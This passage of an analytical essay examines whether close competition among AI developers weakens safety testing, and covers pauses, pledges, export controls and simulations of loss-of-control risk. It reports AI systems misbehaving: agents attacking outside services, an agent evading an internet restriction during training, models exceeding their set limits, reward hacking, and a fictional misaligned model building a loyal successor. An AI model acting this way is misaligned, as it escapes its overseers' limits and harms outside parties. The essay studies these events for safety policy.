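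Anthropic might have dropped the pledge even if it had been well ahead. It would have had less reason to fear being overtaken, but its tests would have been just as ambiguous. The strictest security might also take longer to build than any realistic lead would allow. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without a pause, potentially of years, or restrictions that would slow the company just as much. A lead of six or seven months would not cover that delay.

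Karnofsky sees the policy change mainly as a way to correct design flaws. He denies that a recent shock prompted it and had been arguing for it since February 2025. One flaw was that the pledge put pressure on Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop development, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Two weeks before it released the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective.

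Close competition would probably increase this pressure, because a rival could use a pause to take the lead. A company could then run all its planned tests and still interpret doubtful results too favorably. Outsiders would find this much harder to detect than a shortened test or a missing report.

### What critics said

The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, blamed the new policy on profit incentives, describing it as part of a trend in which Anthropic and other leading companies weakened their commitments as those incentives grew. It added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release AI they considered highly dangerous. Profit incentives overlap with competitive pressure but are different from it, since a monopolist would also lose revenue by pausing.

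Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning and might have led governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high but defends the release will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without agreeing, as Anthropic has, to publish more about their risks. They argue that if Anthropic thinks companies can't solve the problem individually, it should campaign harder for regulation.

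Their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

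If he is right, dropping the pledge changed little about what Anthropic would have done in a crisis. The new text would then be evidence of competitive pressure that had existed for some time, not of a sudden change in February 2026. But Karnofsky thinks the old policy strengthened Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, because staff in many departments knew that the company had publicly set that goal.

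It is uncertain whether the new roadmap will have the same effect. One of its goals was an automated method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is modest evidence because Anthropic set the goal and graded the result. But Williams and Freund also found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. Its current protections appear to be at least as strong as before, although its promises about future models are weaker.

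### Why the cause is hard to establish

Several other things changed while the companies were closely matched, and any of them could have weakened safety work. AI companies became much more valuable. City AM put OpenAI's value at $300 billion in April 2025, and Anthropic reached $965 billion in 2026 before going public. With so much money involved, delays would have become more expensive even without a rival. New training methods also allowed more frequent releases, and the US government became less interested in regulation.

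A close rival may have contributed to all of these changes. A company may release models faster because a competitor has caught up, and politicians may resist safety rules because China is close, as Sacks did when Kimi K3 appeared. Faster releases and looser politics would then be part of how close competition weakens safety work, rather than separate explanations. Comparing only companies that release models equally fast would therefore miss some of the effect of competition, although ignoring release speed altogether risks blaming competition for something that better training methods caused.

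New requirements for frontier developers in California and the European Union work against competitive pressure to weaken safety work. OpenAI has published a separate framework explaining how it meets them. If companies' safety reports improve, it may be because the law now requires the reports, even if companies still have a competitive incentive to do less.

The evidence also lacks a good comparison with a company that was clearly ahead. Since early 2025, the leading American developer has usually had another less than three months behind it. GPT-4 is the closest comparison, because OpenAI tested it for six months and probably had a clearer lead at the time. But it is one model from one company, and OpenAI's finances, methods and political environment were all different in 2023.

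The public cases may not be typical either. Testers have more reason to call a journalist when they think a company is being reckless than when their work goes as planned, so public reports could make cuts look more common than they are. But companies may also have made cuts that nobody disclosed.

### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful data would be each company's original testing plan for every model and a record of the testing it actually did. The records should include staff hours and computing power as well as dates, because less frequent testing can be more thorough. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six after finding that frequent rounds left its teams less able to test thoroughly. Each company's own estimate of its lead on each date would also be useful.

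Sudden changes in a rival's position would be especially informative. DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 both surprised many people. Suppose an American company had planned to test a coding model for 30 days and cut that to 12 in the week after K3 appeared, but kept a 30-day plan for a model that did not compete with K3. Investors, training methods and politics would hardly have changed in a week, so K3 would be the most likely cause of the cut.

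Commercial pressure can also change when capability does not. When the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's rivals faced less competition for foreign customers, but Fable 5 was as capable as before. If those rivals had then allowed more time for safety tests, this would suggest that they had been hurrying to win customers, not only to have the best model. The restriction may have been too short to show such an effect. Google offers another comparison because it can fund AI research with advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling AI. If the capability gap is what matters, Google should cut its safety tests about as much as they do when a rival overtakes it. With so few companies, though, one unusual chief executive could distort the result.

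Records of decisions would help explain individual cases. OpenAI documents its Safety Advisory Group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary. An independent reviewer with access to the full records could check how often managers mentioned a competitor when they shortened a test. Such records can be incomplete, and even sincere explanations may differ in emphasis, as Anthropic's and Karnofsky's do.

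Researchers would also need to know whether the shorter tests were worse. They could retest models that a company had tested for only a few days, this time for several months, using only methods that existed at release. If the longer tests found serious dangers the company had missed, the company had sacrificed safety for speed. If they found almost nothing new, it had mostly become more efficient, even if it hurried because a rival was close.

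## Evidence that developers held back while rivals were close

Since May 2025, several AI companies nearly level with their rivals have taken precautions that no law required, including burdensome ones. This is evidence against the claim that close competition always leads companies to cut safety work. Some of the precautions are weaker evidence because they took little effort or followed a security failure that the company had to fix anyway.

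### Precautions in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out. Google and OpenAI had both set records on Epoch AI's index that spring, so Anthropic took on this burden while it was behind.

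OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July, about a week after xAI released Grok 4. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies chose caution when the evidence was uncertain, despite the kind of pressure Karnofsky described. But neither lost much time, because each released its product on the day it announced the safeguards.

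OpenAI did delay another product that month, an open-weight model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed it for the second time in four weeks so that staff could run more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Moonshot released a competing open model, Kimi K2, the same week. OpenAI released its model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

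In late August OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual filters switched off. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy instead of guessing. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. At the start of that month Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but Wired reported that Anthropic would still allow access for safety tests. So two close rivals could check each other's work during a commercial dispute. Neither had to slow down to do it, because the tested models were already on sale.

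### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped far more work in 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, along with four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and reports that smaller training runs continued.

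OpenAI had another reason for caution on 7 August, when it decided that its new model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August. It released Astra itself on 3 September.

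The pauses were short, but some of the sacrifices developers made will last. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and it estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work. A company racing with no regard for safety would spend that computing power on experiments. The estimate is OpenAI's own, but the monitoring is better evidence of a lasting sacrifice than a two-week pause.

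According to the Press Trust of India (2026), OpenAI paused work again after an agent got around an internet restriction during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It set no end date but said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

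Days later Reuters (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests. Shelving a planned product is a larger sacrifice than pausing background work, and OpenAI did it while Anthropic was close behind or level. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers would avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions.

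### Anthropic's freezes and Meta's delay

Anthropic also interrupted its work before any public incident. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. In April it paused all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and removed those until they were fixed. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

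The April freeze counts against the claim that rivals always cut corners, because Anthropic could have kept training on the flawed tasks and few outsiders would have known. But the freeze happened because Anthropic had been producing environments faster than its staff and software could check them, which supports the claim. Anthropic doesn't blame competitors for that pace, but a company with a comfortable lead would have had less reason to keep it up.

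Anthropic's next pauses followed accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cases, after an outside evaluator left internet access open by mistake. UK AISI then reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during AISI's tests. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

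Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during those months. But Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research, and rivals could not train their models on its outputs, so Anthropic's actual lead may have shrunk less than its lead in released models.

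Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat (2026) reported that he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. If every company will hold back its own dangerous models, an agreement adds little. But his position fails if one company would hold back only when it knew that the others would too.

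Some delays in 2026 were involuntary. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These cases show that a government can make close rivals hold back, but they don't show whether the rivals would do so on their own.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later passed 1,200.

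In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The employees argued that no company or country could slow progress alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

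The letter is evidence that many people inside the companies saw their situation as a trap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described that situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter fits a trust dilemma at least as well. The signers wanted tools that would let companies slow down together. Those tools would be enough only if most companies would rather keep such an agreement than break it. However, the signers gave up little by signing, and employees do not decide what their companies do.

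### Amodei's proposal and Altman's pledge

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Under his proposal, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

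His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its training and safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

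Altman soon agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

The exchange was a small test of reciprocity. Anthropic committed first, without conditions, and OpenAI, its closest rival, promised to do the same. This step was easy to match because evaluators take up staff time and learn secrets but do not stop a training run. If OpenAI had broken its promise, Anthropic would have lost little by keeping its own. An agreement to slow research is harder because a company that slows down alone risks losing first place.

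Evaluators could still make that bargain easier by shortening the time rivals can hide new capabilities, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator inside each company could report a broken promise months before a new model revealed it, but only if evaluators could see training plans and were free to publish what they found.

By 15 October Anthropic had met part of that condition. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require the removal of customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers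 employee-level access*). The UA.News article still described OpenAI's matching step as a promise.

In December, Mowshowitz judged that neither company had fully kept the commitment. He wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both were doing good things but were not giving evaluators truly employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Close competition could make this worse, because a trade secret is worth most when a rival is close enough to use it immediately.

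If OpenAI gives evaluators full access, it will also be hard to tell how much it is responding to Anthropic and how much to the White House. In late September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes.

Amodei thinks restraint can spread without an agreement. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company attracts good researchers by behaving responsibly, and others copy it to avoid losing recruits. Amodei says that when recruits told other companies which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right, a company close to its rivals can still set an example, but with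 less influence than a clear leader would have.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, so that it would behave as intended more reliably. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It would wait longer if the work was not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

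This is better evidence than the summer pauses, because Anthropic had no accident to deal with and, by Parekh's scores, was tied with OpenAI. Anthropic also went further than it had earlier said was workable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to agree.

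Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company (Parekh), roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment, so Anthropic may have started small for other reasons, but the difference is what one would expect if close rivals limit how far a company will go by itself.

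Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough, and it kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches concedes that the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there could have legal consequences. METR's staff might also be able to confirm the dates if their access covers training schedules.

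A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. It also called for restraint, but it did not include a matching six-week delay. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

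### How much the companies risked

Rivals kept releasing models while others held back, as the table shows.

| What the company held back | When | What a rival released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, an open-weight model | July to August 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 |
| Anthropic, the public release of Mythos | February to June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI, parts of its training | July to August 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 |
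| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 2026 | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | Google, Gemini 4 Neon |

These companies held back without requiring their rivals to do the same. Neither Anthropic's behavior in November nor OpenAI's in September fits the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that rivals who are exactly level will take no precautions.

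One explanation is that the delays were too short to leave a company permanently behind. At the usual pace on Epoch AI's index, a company that stopped completely for two weeks would fall about 0.6 points behind, and one that stopped for six weeks, 1.7 points. OpenAI was two points behind Google at the end of 2025 and later regained the lead. Most of the pauses covered only part of a company's work, so they set the company back less than a complete stop would have. The teams in Armstrong's model run a single race with no later chance to catch up, while these companies expected to be able to.

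In a takeoff, even a short delay could leave a company far behind. On Gan's growth path, a company that starts six weeks late is at 7 percent of full scale when its rival reaches 10 percent, six months in. When the rival finishes, the late company is at about 67 percent. Companies that lose little ground by holding back now could lose much more during a takeoff, so the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about what equally matched companies would do near the end of one.

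The incidents also make the summer's pauses hard to interpret. A company whose agents are attacking outsiders faces lawsuits, angry customers and political pressure, so it would want to repair its systems even if it cared only about profit. Competition did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from making these repairs, but it may have contributed to the weak precautions that made them necessary. Waiting for an accident before slowing down is adequate only while accidents remain small, and Anthropic later admitted in a follow-up to its incident reports that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

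Investors also didn't always seem to see restraint as costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement, Parekh reports. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. But a newly listed company might profit from a reputation for caution, and if so, it could delay a model without losing much.

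All of the companies that held back are American, so their restraint may not carry over to rival states, which share no government. The companies were also watching domestic rivals and believed that China was further behind. Amodei has said the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. A six-week delay fits within that lead, but two states that were exactly level would have no lead to draw on.

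## Whether a lead gives time for safety

The main reason to think a clear lead is safer than near-parity is that a party well ahead can stop to work on safety and still finish first, while a party level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it stops. In the United States, this has become an argument for keeping China behind.

### The argument for a clear lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who helped build the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, considered whether developers should publish their code and methods. He argued that publishing spreads the benefits of AI but also helps followers catch up, which gives the leader less chance to pause near the end of development and add precautions. He worried that close competitors would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to finish first.

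Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in 2024. He wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He thought the risks would be greatest if democracies and authoritarian states were almost level during a takeoff, because each would be too afraid of the other to be careful.

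Amodei also argued for keeping China behind in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 about a week after DeepSeek released R1, but his reasons concerned power more than safety. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. He doubted that this balance would last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might use it to build still better AI and make a temporary lead permanent.

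By September 2026 Amodei was also connecting the lead to safety. He thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects could move ahead if those companies slowed further (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

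The present lead is only a matter of months, which is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. If American companies slowed down by that much, they would use up the whole lead, unless it grew or China slowed down too.

The timing of a leader's pause also matters. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers had little to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe a similar argument in its favor, which is that if alignment research needs advanced models, slowing down delays that research too. A leader is best placed to avoid this problem, because it can build the most advanced model and then stop to study it.

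### How long a leader could stop

A six-month lead may last longer than six months after the leader stops. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to learn from the leader, so its progress slows.

Let G be the capability gap when the leader stops, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If a and δ stay constant, the follower's catch-up time in months is

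T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Suppose the leader is 12 points ahead and both parties are gaining two points a month, so the follower is six months behind. The follower gets 0.4 points a month from its own research and 1.6 from the leader, so δ, the fraction of the gap it gains from the leader each month, is about 0.13. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. It closes more than eight points in the first six months, but by then it is gaining only 0.9 points a month because the gap is smaller, and the last 3.7 points take another six months. If all of its two points a month had come from its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

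The follower can still catch up in less time than the lag if, unlike here, it was already improving faster than the leader and copying does not get harder as the gap narrows.

Both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and Gan did not derive the 12 months from data. Gan calculates how much the follower must depend on the leader for both numbers to hold. In the full model, where progress accelerates, the follower must get 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. With constant speeds, the share would be 58 percent for a lag of eight months and 94 percent for a lag of four.

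Chinese developers do seem to depend heavily on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. Chinese companies benefit from distillation, methods that American companies have already proven, and stolen secrets. The estimate makes a large dependence more plausible, but it does not confirm Gan's 12 months because a lag is not the same as a catch-up time.

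Still, a follower that could do its own research may choose to copy because copying takes fewer resources. If the leader stopped and there was little left to copy, a Chinese company could move engineers from distillation to original research. In the example, a follower that doubled the progress from its own research to 0.8 points a month when the leader stopped would catch up in about eight months instead of 12.

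A leader may also be able to slow down without stopping. In Gan's full model, the leader could cut capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 5 percent and still stay ahead until the end of the takeoff. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

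American companies might keep or even widen their lead if they waited an extra six months before releasing each finished model, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The delay would also give testers more time before the public could use a model. But it wouldn't slow the development of more capable models inside the company, so it would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of one there.

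### What a year's pause could achieve

Gan also simulates the chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control during a takeoff. The chance is 80 percent if both countries race, and 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for the first 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety.

At full speed, the leader uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety. During the pause it uses 55 percent, which by Gan's formulas makes it learn about safety slightly more than twice as fast. After the year-long pause, using a model of any given capability would be about 89 percent less dangerous, compared with 64 percent less after a year of safety research at the usual level.

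The pause does little good without the extra safety research. If the leader pauses but uses the spare computing power to serve customers, the chance of catastrophe is 71 percent, only nine percentage points lower than in a race.

These percentages rest on Gan's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Two of the inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's example: an 18-month takeoff, and a 75 percent chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe if the leader never slows down. Gan also guessed the productivity of safety research, fitting it to that group's view of how much regulation could lower the risk. If the takeoff lasted 36 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 87 percent in a race and 49 percent with the best unilateral pause, which would then start after about 15 months.

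The result depends most on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI. Gan's main simulation assumes that it does, for example through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the follower continues its own dangerous takeoff, and a one-year pause by the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 percent in a race to 94 percent.

A pause achieves more if the follower is careful too. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the chance after a pause would be 62 percent. If the follower kept its own weaker program but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would be 47 percent. A leader that cannot stop its rival's AI from causing a disaster should therefore share what it learns about safety during the pause.

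### How export controls are meant to widen the lead

If a country can pause AI development only for as long as its lead lasts, a wider lead gives it more time. The United States tries to widen its lead mainly through export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Having fewer chips should slow Chinese companies' research. The United States introduced the controls in 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the controls came partly from a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

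Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 did not show that export controls had failed, because they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. If he is right, smuggling will help a follower less as frontier models need more chips, and the lead should grow.

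Anthropic has continued to press for strict controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate, said advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor in the race that the United States could control. In a later policy paper, Anthropic credited the controls with helping preserve democracies' lead in computing power. The paper cited an analysis forecasting that Huawei's total computing power would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

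So far, US export controls on chips have not produced a large lead in models, although 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Without the controls, China might have been level or ahead. But Chinese companies can get around them by smuggling chips or renting them remotely in Southeast Asian data centers, and NDTV reports that the Trump administration has avoided harsher measures against smuggling. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

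Amodei therefore also supports making copying harder, through stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation. He believes all these steps together could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The table shows the effects of some changes of this kind in Gan's model. In each case, the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing first place.

| Change to the follower | Longest pause, in months | Chance of catastrophe |
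|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 15.2 | 18% |

Slowing the follower's learning helps most, because most of the follower's initial progress comes from learning. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since some factors may be much harder to halve than others. Chip controls would have to be severe to matter much in this model. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so slowing the follower's research by 25 percent would require cutting its computing power by about 44 percent. That would give the leader only another month and a half.

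### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

A lead gives time for safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. A government that considers every month of its lead vital will not do so, however long the lead is. Kumari reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead. American models have been ahead since 2023, but the US government has used that lead to do little more than delay a few releases.

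A lead over China also doesn't by itself give any one American company time to slow down. In November 2026 China was seven months behind, but OpenAI could not have stopped for six months without falling behind Anthropic, which was level with OpenAI. To use the national lead, the government would have to slow every leading American company, or the companies would have to agree to slow down together. The commitment to delay in Anthropic's safety policy applies mainly when the company has a significant lead over all its competitors, including American ones.

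*AI 2027*, a 2025 work of fiction by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates the choice with two endings. In both, researchers at OpenBrain, an American company about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, find signs that their best model is misaligned. In the first ending, the people in charge fear losing to China and keep using the model. It designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to humans, and AI eventually kills almost everyone.

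In the second ending, OpenBrain slows down, shuts off the model and trains replacements whose reasoning people can read. The US government gives the company much of its American competitors' computing power, which helps it stay ahead of China despite the delay. Humans keep control of AI, although a small group of them ends up with enormous power.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the same two-month lead in both endings but survives only in the one where it uses that lead for safety work. Its authors chose how quickly the work succeeds, so the story is not evidence that two months would be enough. It does show how a country could extend a short lead by ending competition among its own AI companies, though this would concentrate power in one company and its overseers.

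### How slowing down at home can raise the risk

Even a leader that gives up part of its lead can do so in a harmful way. Gan compares several rules that the leading country might impose on its own developers while the follower continues at full speed. As before, the table assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
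|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Caps the risk it takes each month | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Raises safety to 25% of computing power by serving fewer customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Also cuts capability research to 5% | 41% | 11% | 31% |

Without a follower, a cap on monthly risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and requiring researchers to use older models would lower it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when the risk is highest and a model a few months old is far weaker than the newest one. This gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with weaker precautions, so the world faces two very capable, poorly understood systems at once.

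Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research works in a similar way, as does the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Gan's lag is months long, so a 14-day wait should have a much smaller effect. A 90-day wait could be more of a problem if it applied only in the United States and China was close behind.

The last two rows show safer ways to use a lead. Cutting research to 5 percent spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, so the leader spends more time at low levels of capability, where mistakes do less damage. Taking computing power from customers reduces the leader's revenue but doesn't shorten its lead, because research continues at full speed.

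A leader can also go too slowly. If it put 25 percent of its computing power into safety and only 0.85 percent into capability research, it would barely finish first, after 47 months. The chance of catastrophe would still be 67 percent, almost all of it from the follower's AI, because the follower would spend years with dangerous systems of its own.

### Whether pursuing a lead makes the follower race harder

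In Gan's simulations, the follower's research never responds to what the leader does, but a real government that sees its rival trying to widen the gap may spend more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. They say a country that wants to win a race has two priorities: to avoid slowing its own development and to slow its competitors'. Amodei rejects the first but keeps the second, and a Chinese official might see little difference between his position and trying to win the race.

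A strong response from the follower could cancel the benefit of a wider lead. In the earlier example, if the leader's security measures halved the rate at which the follower learned from it, the leader could pause for about 16 months instead of 12. But if the follower reacted by doubling its own research, the pause would shrink to about 10 months.

China shows signs of such a response. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was willing to sell, to develop its own industry. It also reports that Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in AI. But China might have wanted its own chip industry even without the controls, and much of this spending may strengthen its economy without bringing it closer to superintelligence.

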